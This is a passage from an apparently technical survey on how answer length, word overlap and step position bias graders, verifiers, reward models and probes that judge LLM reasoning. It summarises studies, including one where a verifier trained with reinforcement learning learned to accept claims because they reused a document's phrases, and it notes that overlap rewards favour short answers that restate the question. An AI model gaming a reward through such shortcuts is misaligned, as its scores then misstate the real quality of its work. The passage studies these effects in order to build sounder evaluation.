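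The formula fails when the grader's mistakes and the signal depend on the same feature. Imagine a test with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. In each group, half the answers have 10 words and half have 40, so length carries no information about correctness, and the true AUROC of shortness is 0.5. Every correct answer contains the whole 10-word reference, and every wrong answer shares few words with it. A grader using F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 then marks only the 25 short correct answers as correct. The 75 answers that it marks wrong include 50 long ones and 25 short ones. Shortness ranks the accepted answers above the 50 long ones and ties with the 25 short ones, so its measured AUROC is

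$$\frac{50 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 25}{75} \approx 0.83.$$

Suppose a useful confidence score has a true AUROC of 0.8 and is unrelated to length. The formula holds for this score, with $p = 1$ and $q = 50/75$, and gives a measured AUROC of 0.70, which is lower than the worthless signal's. A signal that preferred long answers would be equally worthless but would have a measured AUROC of 0.17. More data would not help, because all these errors come from the grader's rule rather than from chance.

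Like length, rare words are a possible shared cause, as Santilli and colleagues point out. An unusual word in an answer can lower both the model's confidence and the answer's overlap with a reference that uses a common synonym. A grader that wrongly rejects such answers makes the confidence score look better than it is.

### What happens on real questions

To see whether this matters in practice, Santilli and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the grader. They combined four question-answering datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters, eight confidence scores and seven graders. The graders included word-overlap measures, similarity between embeddings (numerical vectors that represent a text's meaning) and judge models. They prompted the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

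The ranking of the confidence scores changed with the grader. The two length-only baselines fell to last place under the judge models, and sequence probability, its per-token average and the probes also changed rank considerably. Sequence probability and F1 both fall as an answer gets longer, which may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in an earlier benchmark.

Because changes in rank alone do not show which grader to trust, the researchers had people check 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each of three datasets. Each answer went to four raters, who decided whether it meant the same as the reference. The judge models agreed most with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall with the strictest cut-off, which requires the whole reference to appear in the answer. Most of the overlap and embedding graders in common use agreed poorly, and some agreed no better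 than chance because of a badly chosen cut-off.

No single cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 would solve this, because the best value differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. F1 was still strongly related to length among answers on which all the raters agreed, so longer answers being wrong more often does not fully explain the relation. AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, separated right from wrong answers regardless of their length.

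Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models but list several limits. A judge's reliability depends on the model and the prompt, and judging takes much more computation than counting words. If the same model grades the answers and produces the confidence scores, its mistakes may affect both. The same vocabulary or writing style could also bias both a model's stated confidence and a judge's grades. Evaluators should compare any judge with human ratings before using it on a new task.

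The human check covered only answers from one model, each about a sentence long. A judge that can compare one sentence with a short reference may do worse on several pages of mathematics. Where a program can match the final answer, neither the judge nor the human check is needed, although length can still predict correctness.

### Comparing solutions step by step

A matching final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, so researchers have also compared the steps of a solution with those of a reference. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed a set of measures for scoring step-by-step reasoning. Many need only the question and the generated solution, but several require a reference. These compare embeddings instead of counting shared words, so a paraphrase can still match.

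For each step $h_i$ of a generated solution, the method finds the most similar step $r_j$ of the reference. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The measure called reasoning alignment averages this over all $N$ generated steps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1+\max_j \cos(h_i, r_j)}{2}.$$

A step with a cosine of 0 to every reference step still gets 0.5. Two related measures use the lowest match instead of the average. The redundancy score is the lowest match among the generated steps and is meant to detect a step that the reference does not need. The missing-step score is the lowest match among the reference steps when each is compared with the generated solution.

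Both of these measures depend on length because of their formulas. Adding a step can lower the redundancy score but never raise it. The missing-step score can only rise or stay the same, because each reference step has one more candidate to match. Longer solutions therefore tend to look more redundant and more complete, whatever their steps contain.

All these measures compare a solution with a reference, so a correct solution that uses a different method will score poorly, while a solution that copies the reference but gets a number wrong in the middle may score well. Golovneva and colleagues partly address this with separate tests, in which another model estimates how likely two steps are to contradict each other.

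### Overlap as a reward

The weakness of overlap becomes clearer when a program uses it to choose responses or train a model. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) tested this as a baseline in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. Their own method, FLIP, shows a response to a small language model, asks it to guess the instruction behind it, and uses the unigram F1 between the guess and the real instruction as the reward. To check whether the guessing mattered, they replaced the guess with the response itself and computed its F1 with the instruction.

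They compared the two rewards using best-of-N on four benchmarks with 300 instructions each. AlpacaEval and Human Interest contain open-ended requests, MATH contains competition problems, and IFEval tests whether a response follows precise instructions. The results are reward scores for the first two benchmarks and percentages for the last two.

| Benchmark | One response | Best of 16 by overlap | Best of 16 by FLIP |
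|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 2.96 | 3.15 | 3.80 |
| MATH | 23.67 | 22.33 | 27.13 |
| Human Interest | 29.99 | 24.71 | 31.51 |
| IFEval | 54.00 | 52.33 | 62.50 |

Overlap was clearly harmful on Human Interest, where the result got worse with every candidate added. On MATH and IFEval, the drop from a single response was only four or five items out of 300, so it is safer to conclude that overlap was useless than that it was harmful.

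The formula for F1 explains much of this. A response that copies a 30-word instruction scores 1.0, while a 200-word solution that shares 20 words with it scores 40/230, or 0.17. Selecting responses by overlap therefore favours short ones that restate the question, and reinforcement learning would push a model towards them too. Wang and colleagues found that FLIP did not have this effect. After training with FLIP, the share of responses that repeated the full prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it stayed at about 35%.

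FLIP uses word overlap to compare the guessed and real instructions. With unigram F1 as the measure, its average accuracy was 37.4% on a benchmark where chance is 25%, against 36.1% with the best embedding measure. Instructions are short, and a single name or number can change their meaning. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but no words in common. Overlap seems to work best when both texts are short and exact wording matters.

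The FLIP baseline compares a response with the instruction, which the model can see and copy. A reference solution is normally hidden, so the model cannot copy it directly. The baseline's failure therefore does not rule out reference overlap as a reward. Wang and colleagues cite a method by Chang and others (2025) that rewards responses by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a response also occur in the reference. The paper's title calls BLEU "surprisingly effective" for instruction following. A model trained on this reward could still learn the typical length and phrasing of the references, which would raise its score whether or not its reasoning improved.

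### A verifier that learned the shortcut

A verifier can also learn to rely on word overlap even when the reward doesn't include it. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a document supports a claim by writing a short rationale and then answering yes or no. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. Guessing gives 50%.

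Training on written rationales brought the model to 78.1%. Starting from such a model, the researchers then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for correct answers and correct format, but balanced accuracy reached only 74.2%. Reading the outputs, they found that the model often answered yes because the claim reused phrases from the document, without checking whether the document supported it. The correctness reward had trained the model to detect overlap, presumably because reused phrases often accompany supported claims in the training data.

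Their GSMClaims benchmark makes this shortcut much less useful. It turns each grade-school maths problem into a document with two claims, one giving the correct result and one giving a plausible wrong result. Both claims concern the same problem, so their overlap with the document should be similar. The test is balanced, so guessing would get 50% right. The model trained on rationales got 52.2%, and an older verifier seven times its size got 51.3%.

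This does not prove that the verifiers used overlap elsewhere. Arithmetic mistakes were the largest group of errors on GSMClaims, at 43.2%, and a model this small may be unable to do the arithmetic. The audit of outputs is better evidence for the shortcut, but it relies on manual reading, and Rao and colleagues do not estimate how much of the verifier's score is due to overlap. The overlap is also with a source document, which plays a different role from a reference solution.

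### Rewards learned from expert solutions

A similar risk arises when developers have expert solutions but no program that can check answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes R-AIRL, a method for this situation. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and infers a reward that would explain them.

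In R-AIRL, a critic model reads a solution and gives each token a probability $D$ that it belongs to a good one. The reward for the token is

$$\log D - \log(1-D),$$

which is 0 when $D$ is 0.5 and about 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9. The reward for a whole solution is an average over its tokens, so a long solution does not gain just by having more terms. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the model that writes the solutions.

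If the critic is trained in the obvious way, with all expert solutions labelled good and all model solutions labelled bad, it could score well by detecting who wrote the text. Experts may use certain phrases, write shorter steps or lay out equations in a particular way, none of which makes a solution correct.

Fanconi and colleagues change the labels in two ways. They count a model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's. They also add errors to copies of the expert solutions and label these copies as bad. For grade-school maths, a program changes a number, reverses an arithmetic sign or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and general questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

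Both classes now contain expert text and model text, so authorship alone no longer determines the label. It may still help slightly in predicting the label, because half of the expert text is good when each expert solution has one damaged copy, while half of the model's text is good only if the model answers about half the questions correctly. The damaged copies also make overlap a weaker cue, since a solution with one changed number is labelled bad even though it shares nearly all its words with the expert's.

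An experiment with a 3B model on grade-school maths shows what each change adds. The last column gives the gain in accuracy from choosing among several sampled solutions by reward instead of at random.

| Critic's training data | AUROC | Gain from selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert text against model text | 0.62 | 4 |
| Labels from answer agreement | 0.77 | 8 |
| + changed numbers | 0.78 | 10 |
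| + swapped numbers | 0.84 | 15 |
| + changed signs | 0.85 | 18 |

The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 with the plain split to 0.47 with answer agreement and 0.54 with all the corruptions. The correlation with format cues fell from 0.28 at an earlier stage to 0.11. The gain from selection is especially informative because all candidates answer the same question. Calibration, meaning how well the critic's probabilities match actual success rates, got worse. The average error was 8% for the plain split and 31% for the last critic in the table.

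The learned reward was also useful for training. The best of three R-AIRL variants beat imitation of the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though picking the best of three favours R-AIRL. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, accuracy was 70.1% with imitation, 85.8% with R-AIRL and 89.0% with a reward for matching the true answer. The R-AIRL variant that used the score of every token did much worse, at 38.4%. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

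Using the reward to select the best of 16 solutions beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases, but majority voting is a harder baseline. Among solutions to grade-school maths problems from the imitation-trained Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting raised accuracy by 15.6 points, while selecting by the best reward raised it by 11.3. Weighting the votes by that reward raised accuracy by 16.4 points, 0.8 more than voting alone.

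Critics also worked outside the dataset they were trained on. A Llama-based critic trained on medical questions improved selection on grade-school maths by 12.1 points, as much as one trained on the maths itself. The critic therefore probably did not rely mainly on the vocabulary of one set of expert solutions, though a reliance on length or general style could still transfer between datasets.

### Finding a single changed number

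Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward falls where a solution goes wrong. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems and changed one number or arithmetic sign in the reasoning of each, leaving the final answer alone. They then found the largest drop in reward from one token to the next and counted a hit if it was close to the change.

The hit rates need to be compared with chance, because some windows cover a large part of a short solution. The table gives each hit rate in per cent, followed in brackets by the chance level implied by the reported gains. Two columns are for a critic that scores every token, and the last is for one that scores every 15th token.

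| Model | Every token, within 1 token | Every token, within 7 tokens | Every 15th token, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The highest hit rate is 86.1%, but chance alone would give 56.0%. The narrowest window provides better evidence because its hit rates are four to five times the chance level. The change keeps the length and nearly all the wording the same, so neither can explain why the reward drops at that point.

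However, the critic was trained on the same kinds of change. It may have learned to recognise a number that does not fit its surroundings, which is useful but narrower than recognising faulty reasoning. For mistakes that models make on their own, the paper gives individual examples but no hit rate. The probability that a language model assigns to the text would probably also drop at a number that makes no sense, and comparing the critic with that drop would show how much its training added.

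None of these tests explicitly controls for length or for overlap with the expert solution when the critic scores ordinary responses. A correct solution is likely to contain the same intermediate numbers as the expert's, so a critic that measured only overlap should still tend to score correct solutions higher. The correlation of 0.54 could therefore partly reflect overlap, and length could contribute too. A direct test would regress the reward on response length and ROUGE-L together and check how well the residual predicts correctness.

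There is little direct evidence of how much of a reasoning verifier's score comes from a solution's resemblance to a reference. The work on short factual answers shows that word overlap distorts labels, and the audit of the claim verifier shows that a model can learn to use overlap, but neither measures its share of a reasoning verifier's score.

### Updating the judge during training

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge model to tell reference answers from generated ones, which is the plain split that R-AIRL avoids. The reward for a generated answer is the probability the judge assigns to it being a reference answer. The judge sees the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, and it never receives a correctness label for a generated answer.

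The researchers expect the judge to rely on length, formatting and word choice at first, but they argue that continued training overcomes this. Once the generating model matches the references on such features, the judge must find other differences to keep telling the model's outputs apart from them.

On four-digit multiplication, a model trained this way with a 4B judge reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training with an exact check of the answer. This is a weak test of the argument, because each problem has only one correct answer and a number leaves almost no room for style, so matching the reference is the same as being correct.

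Another task, Countdown-Code, separates the two somewhat better. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and several expressions may be correct. The model solved 87.8% of problems with a 32B judge and 85.8% with an exact check, a difference within the margin of error. With a 1.7B judge, it solved only 71.8%. Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the error more closely, which is consistent with their using more than surface features.

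Even so, the judges could tell generated expressions from reference ones better than chance throughout training. Bou and colleagues suggest that correct expressions may differ from those in the reference set. If so, the reward still penalised some correct answers for not looking like the reference.

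## The position of a step in a multi-step solution

Length and word overlap describe a whole response, but process reward models and step-level probes score single steps, so a step's position in the solution can also act as a surface feature. Late steps tend to be labeled "wrong" more often than early ones, partly because a step that builds on a wrong result usually produces another. The size of this difference also depends on what the label means.

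### Three meanings of a wrong step

An annotator can judge whether each step is valid given the steps before it, or look only for the first mistake in the solution. A program can instead sample continuations from a step to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, without checking whether the step is valid.

Take a small problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 3, but a model writes this solution:

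| Step | Judged alone | First mistake only | Chance that a continuation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | right | right | 0.95 |
| 2. 48 − 30 = 16 rolls are left | wrong | wrong | 0.40 |
| 3. Each bag holds 6 rolls, so divide 16 by 6 | right | no label | 0.30 |
| 4. 16 ÷ 6 = 2, remainder 4 | right | no label | 0.05 |
| 5. The baker fills 2 bags | right | no label | 0 |

The chances in the last column are invented. They don't drop to zero at the mistake, because the leftover rolls may lead a model to go back and check its work. If a program treats a solution as failed once the chance is 0.1 or less, it marks step 4 as the mistake, even though the arithmetic there is correct, while an annotator marks step 2.

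How well position predicts correctness depends on the labeling convention. Suppose that solutions have ten steps and that each step has an independent 10% chance of containing a mistake. If annotators judge each step alone, 10% of the steps are wrong at every position, so position doesn't predict correctness. If they also count every step after the first mistake as wrong, the share of correct steps at step $t$ is $0.9^t$, which falls from 90% at the first step to 35% at the tenth. A signal based only on the step number would then have an AUROC of about 0.71, even though late steps are no more likely than early ones to contain a mistake.

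If annotators stop at the first mistake and leave the rest unlabelled, 10% of the labelled steps at each position are wrong, but the wrong step in a faulty solution is always the last labelled step. If each step is instead labelled with the chance that continuations from it reach the right answer, a solution that ends in a wrong answer must lose its chance of success at some step, so low values are more common near its end.

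The choice of convention can also change which model looks best. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add mistakes to correct solutions of problems that combine text and images, then tested 12 models on finding the first mistake and on finding all mistakes. InternVL2.5-38B had the highest score for the first mistake (55.3) and the lowest for all mistakes (28.2, where random scoring gets 50).

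### Why reward models accept too many steps

PRM800K is a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition maths problems. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), 73.1% of its steps are correct but only 14.2% of its solutions are. A single wrong step makes a solution incorrect, even if its other steps are correct. If each step independently had a 0.731 probability of being correct, the probability of a six-step solution having no mistakes would be $0.731^6$, or about 0.15.

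These rates depend on how researchers prepare the data. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) kept 594,690 of the steps after filtering. Of these, 91.3% were sound, even though the paper counted steps labelled neutral as unsound. A model that accepted every step would be right 91% of the time on this version of PRM800K and 73% on the other.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance makes process reward models too generous. Developers usually train these models with cross-entropy, a loss that compares the predicted probability for each step with that step's own label. Consider a group of steps that the model cannot tell apart, 73.1% of them correct. If the model gives them all the probability $p$, its average loss is

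$$-0.731 \log p - 0.269 \log (1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.731$. A wrong step that reads like a typical right one therefore gets a score of about 0.73 and passes a cut-off of 0.5. If the wrong steps in the training data mostly come late, the model can lower its loss further by giving early steps even higher scores.

Results on PRMBench, a benchmark of steps with known mistakes, fit this account for most models. The figures are percentages.

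| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |

GenPRM-7B has the opposite bias. GPT-4o also accepts many wrong steps, although it is a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated step classifier. Imbalanced training labels therefore probably do not fully explain these errors, and wrong steps may be harder to recognise than right ones.

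Accepting wrong answers does more damage in best-of-N than rejecting right ones. Suppose that a verifier only accepts or rejects, and that the program picks at random among the accepted responses. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every right response, the chance of picking a right one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

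as the number of samples grows. With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ the limit is one third, and more samples cannot raise it. A verifier that never accepts a wrong response has a limit of 1, even if it rejects most of the right ones, because with enough samples it will eventually accept one.

PRISM is a proposed training method meant to make the models stricter. It trains on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same earlier steps, and applies the pairwise loss of outcome reward models to their scores. Both steps in a pair have the same step number, so the model cannot lower its loss by learning that late steps are usually wrong. PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs, so PRISM raises the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a bad next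 step if the simplifications that lead to it are still missing. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

With PRISM, the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. But the added pairs could introduce their own position cue. In most of the 220,000 pairs, the rejected text comes from later in a solution, so a model could learn to penalize wording typical of late steps, such as announcing a final answer.

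### Late steps in medical reasoning

Error rates can rise along a solution even when each step is judged separately. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, audited the reasoning of Qwen3-8B on 1,273 questions from a US medical licensing exam. They gave another language model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the answer key and one step at a time, and had it judge whether the step contained a factual error. It flagged 8.9% of the steps in the first fifth of the reasoning and 46.0% in the last fifth.

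Under this procedure, an error in one step doesn't automatically make later steps count as wrong. But a later step that repeats a false claim is also false, and later steps may involve harder tasks. A solution may open by restating the patient's symptoms and end by ruling out diagnoses, which is easier to get wrong. The answer key could also matter, because a judge given the key can mark a wrong conclusion as an error even if it follows from the previous step. On 500 of the questions, hiding the key lowered the overall error rate only from 31.0% to 28.8%, so the key probably explains little of the higher error rate in later steps.

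Jiang and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each step to predict the judge's labels, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.82. A second probe, trained on the same hidden states to tell early steps from late ones, reached about 0.96. The hidden states evidently encode a step's position almost perfectly. Because position also predicts error, the error probe could have relied on it.

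The published error rates allow a rough estimate of how well position alone would predict errors. If the rate rose evenly from 8.9% to 46.0% across five equal parts, a signal based only on which fifth a step came from would have an AUROC of about 0.69, well above chance but clearly below 0.82.

The researchers also shuffled the labels at random within each question, keeping the number of steps labeled wrong the same. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.60, although one might expect 0.5 because shuffled labels cannot teach it what a faulty step looks like. The researchers attribute this to "nuisance structure" but do not say which kind.

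Differences between questions are the natural explanation, because shuffling within a question does not remove them. Suppose two questions have 10 steps each, with 1 wrong step in the first and 5 in the second. A probe that gives every step in the first question the same error score, and every step in the second the same higher score, will have an AUROC of 0.74, regardless of which steps in each question are wrong. If both questions had the same share of wrong steps, the AUROC would be 0.5.

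Shuffling also breaks the link between a step's position and its label, so position within the solution cannot explain the 0.60. The rise from 0.60 to 0.82 could reflect position, real information about errors, or both. Separating them would require comparing right and wrong steps at similar positions in answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues accept that position and other surface features explain part of the probe's success, and they do not claim that the model knows which of its steps are wrong.

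The main result controls for step position. After training on reasoning written by a stronger model, Qwen3-8B answered more questions correctly, but the share of its steps with errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. Among steps at similar positions, the error rate rose by 10 to 29 percentage points in every part of the solution.

### Finding the step where a solution fails

A probe that detects a wrong answer may not help locate where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on hard maths problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They defined the decisive step using sampled continuations, called rollouts.

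Let $V_t$ be the chance that a continuation from step $t$ reaches the right answer, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. In the larger of their two sets of rollouts, the researchers estimated this chance from 8 or 16 continuations at about every second step. They then took the best chance at this or any later step,

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'},$$

and called the first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less the decisive one. Suppose that the estimates for steps 0 to 5 are 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0. The chance first drops to zero at step 2, but it recovers at step 3, so the values of $V^*$ are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The decisive step is step 4.

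Only some wrong solutions have such a step. For the 4B model, about 56% of wrong solutions were unrecoverable from the start by this measure, and about 5% were still recoverable at the last point tested. The remaining 39% became unrecoverable partway through. When there was a decisive step, it tended to come late, at a median relative position of 0.70 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 8B model.

A very simple rule can exploit this. For a solution with $L$ steps, it predicts that the decisive step is number

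$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where $f$ is a single fraction chosen on other problems. With $f = 0.75$ and 21 steps, it names step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the decisive one. On 2,289 solutions from the 4B model, this rule had a hit rate of 46.9% without reading a word of the reasoning.

The researchers compared the rule with a probe that read the hidden states of the complete solution and gave each step a probability of being decisive. They trained the probe five times under each of two weightings of a side task. Its average hit rate was 46.3% under one weighting and 45.2% under the other, and none of the ten runs beat the rule. For the 8B model, they tested a probe trained to predict the success rates of rollouts. It reached 42.9% or 40.5%, depending on its inputs, while the rule reached 50.3%.

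The probe and the rule had about the same hit rate but often succeeded on different solutions. In each of the ten runs, the probe alone found the decisive step about as often as the rule alone did, and these cases together made up about a third of the solutions. Averaging the five probes trained under one weighting beat the rule by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. Under the other weighting, the gain was 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero. The probes seem to have picked up a little information beyond length, but not enough for a single probe to do better than the rule.

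A different probe, which predicted whether the final answer would be right, gave lower scores at the decisive step, an apparent sign of trouble. Position also accounts for much of this drop. For the 8B model, the score at the decisive step was 0.035 lower than at the other steps of the same solution, but only 0.005 lower when compared only with steps at similar relative positions. For the 4B model, the difference shrank from 0.021 to 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero.

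Subhnil and colleagues state several limits. They read each hidden state at or before the end of its step, and for about half of the solutions, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. The labels are also noisy because they rest on few rollouts. Labels based on 8 rollouts per point agreed with a more thorough search in 64% of cases, and those based on 16 rollouts agreed in 75%. Nobody knows what a perfect predictor would score against such labels.

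The researchers think the noisy labels matter more than the misplaced readings. Their results cover one model family and one kind of problem, and do not show whether another probe could find the decisive step.

### Rules that locate failures without reading the run

Language-model agents, which call tools and change records over many steps, raise the same problem. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer, and the final state of a database shows whether it succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to locate the decisive step in failed runs.

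For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, always naming the last step was right in 96% of the failed retail runs and 88% of the failed airline runs. Picking the step with the most unusual hidden state was right in 12% and 53%, respectively. For a 70B agent on airline tasks, naming the last step was right in 67% of failed runs, and picking the most unusual hidden state was right in 31%.

The rule succeeds because of how the labels were assigned. The researchers replayed each run to find the first action after which the customer's goal was out of reach. Most failing agents never took such an action but gave up, and in those cases the label went by convention to the point where the agent handed over to a human or last used a tool. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%) of the 8B agent's 596 failures. Where replay confirmed the decisive step, naming the last step did little better than chance.

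The same convention also lowered the accuracy of judge models. Mistral-Small-24B located the labelled step in 41% of the 8B agent's airline failures, and in 85% after the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step. Most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive", though even with the instruction it did slightly worse than the rule.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much more accurate a method is than the best rule that uses only a step's position. An evaluator uses a random half of the runs to find whether always naming the first, the middle or the last step works best, then scores that rule on the other half and subtracts its accuracy from the method's.

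On ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions labelled with the first wrong step, the best positional rule was only about 1.1 times as accurate as random guessing, compared with an average of 1.9 to 3.3 times on benchmarks of agent runs. In 6 of 30 comparisons, all involving judge models on ProcessBench, the method showed a reliable gain over its positional rule. Several systems published by other researchers do beat the rule on agent runs, by a factor of up to 3.2.

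Length is more useful for detecting that a run failed than for locating the failure. On the τ-bench runs, step count alone detected failure with an AUROC of 0.716. Failed runs had longer transcripts than successful ones in the airline domain but slightly shorter ones in retail.

Position can also seem uninformative when a closely related cue reveals which step contains the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 benchmark runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had caused an error in each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then letting the run continue. The later steps contained no reasoning. A rule that always named the final step or the one before it was right in 2 runs, while a rule that named the last step with any written reasoning was right in 310.

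Four judges trained on these labels learned the cue and scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1 without this training scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4. On AFTraj, another benchmark, always naming the fourth turn was right in 25.8% of the failed runs, about half of GPT-4.1's 50.3%. Position therefore helps there but does not explain the whole score.

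### Judges that are too strict with late steps

If a judge model provides the labels, they can also depend on a step's position. Murugaboopathy and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate all 594,690 steps of their filtered PRM800K data as sound or unsound, and compared its ratings with the human labels. In the first fifth of the solutions, the share of steps it accepted was 2.7 percentage points higher than the share the human labelers accepted. It then became steadily stricter. In the last fifth, it accepted 59.9% of the steps, while the human labelers accepted 92.1%.

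For steps longer than 200 characters, GPT-5-mini's rate was also too low, by about 30 points. Later steps tend to be longer, so the two figures partly describe the same steps. The researchers suggest two further causes. The judge may be less likely to accept a step when more text comes before it, and it may fail to separate a step's soundness from its closeness to the final answer.

People accepted late steps about as often as steps in general, so the decline comes from the judge. A probe or reward model trained on the judge's ratings would learn to give late and long steps lower scores, and would be rewarded for doing so when tested against the same ratings.

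The rise in errors in the medical audit could be partly of this kind, since a judge model also produced those labels. That judge received each step without the preceding ones, so it could not have become stricter as the text grew. Two clinical experts confirmed that errors increased after training, but Jiang and colleagues do not report expert error rates by position.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues tried two corrections. The simpler one describes the judge's bias in its prompt before asking it to rate new steps. The prompt states how far the judge's ratings fall below human ratings overall, which kinds of step it marks down most, and that it is too strict with late steps. On 1,000 steps, the gap between the shares of steps rated sound by the judge and by humans fell from 7.8 points to 0.9. The judge rated more steps as sound but was only slightly better at distinguishing sound steps from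 unsound ones. On a sample with equal numbers of each, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%. Using a single message for the whole dataset also undercorrected the ratings of late steps.

The other correction leaves the ratings alone and adjusts the statistics computed from them. This method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), uses human labels for a small random sample of steps. On this sample, the researchers train a model to predict the human label from the judge's rating and from the step's type, position, length and difficulty. Let $\hat\mu$ be its prediction for a step, $Y$ the human label (1 for sound, 0 for unsound) and $\pi$ the share of steps that people labelled. The method gives each unlabelled step the value $\hat\mu$ and each labelled step the value

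$$\tilde Y = \hat\mu + \frac{Y - \hat\mu}{\pi}.$$

Suppose that people labelled one step in ten and that the prediction for a certain kind of step is 0.8, although 90% of these steps are sound. Unlabelled steps get 0.8, labelled sound steps get 2.8 and labelled unsound steps get −7.2. The single values look absurd, but their expected average is right:

$$0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1\,(0.9 \cdot 2.8 - 0.1 \cdot 7.2) = 0.9.$$

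The few labelled steps correct for the error in all the predictions, even if the predictions are poor, provided that people label a random sample. Analysts can then regress $\tilde Y$ on position, for example, to estimate how soundness changes with position without carrying over the judge's bias against late steps.

To test this, the researchers ran a regression on all the human labels and measured how far estimates from smaller samples differed from its coefficients. With 200 labelled steps, the typical error was 6.09 using only those labels and 0.84 using DSL. A sample of 200 contains only about 17 unsound steps, too few to estimate the effects of nine features. With about 1,200 labels the two methods were equally accurate, and between roughly 2,900 and 17,000 the human labels alone did slightly better. DSL corrects towards human judgment, so it does not remove any bias the annotators have.

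The steps of one problem also resemble each other, and ignoring this makes an analysis look more precise than it is. When the researchers treated each problem as a unit, the standard errors of their regressions roughly tripled.

They also used the predictions $\hat\mu$ to rank candidate solutions to each of 7,348 maths problems by average predicted soundness. Choosing the top-ranked solution was 13.7 points more accurate than choosing by GPT-5-mini's raw ratings, and about as accurate as choosing by human labels. The researchers point out that the predictions are fractions, so they break ties that averages of yes-or-no ratings often leave between solutions.

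However, the predictions also use the length, position and type of each step, so part of the 13.7-point gain may come from these features. Ranking the same candidates by step length and number of steps alone would show how much.

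## Regression, residualisation and matching

Ranking responses by length or step position alone shows how well that surface feature predicts correctness, but not what a learned score adds to it. Regression estimates this by removing the part of the score that the feature predicts. Matching compares only responses with similar values of the feature.

### Subtracting the predicted part

Residualisation takes three steps. An analyst fits the straight line that best predicts the score $s$ from the feature $x$,

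$$\hat s = a + bx,$$

subtracts the prediction from each score, and tests whether the remainder, $s - \hat s$, still separates right answers from wrong ones. This remainder is the residual. If $x$ is length, a positive residual means that a response scored higher than responses of its length usually do.

The four responses used earlier to explain correlation had 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and scores of 2, 4, 3 and 5. The best-fitting line is $\hat s = 1.5 + 0.008x$, where $\hat s$ is the predicted score and $x$ is the length in tokens. Suppose the two longer responses are correct.

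| Tokens | Score | Predicted score | Residual | Label |
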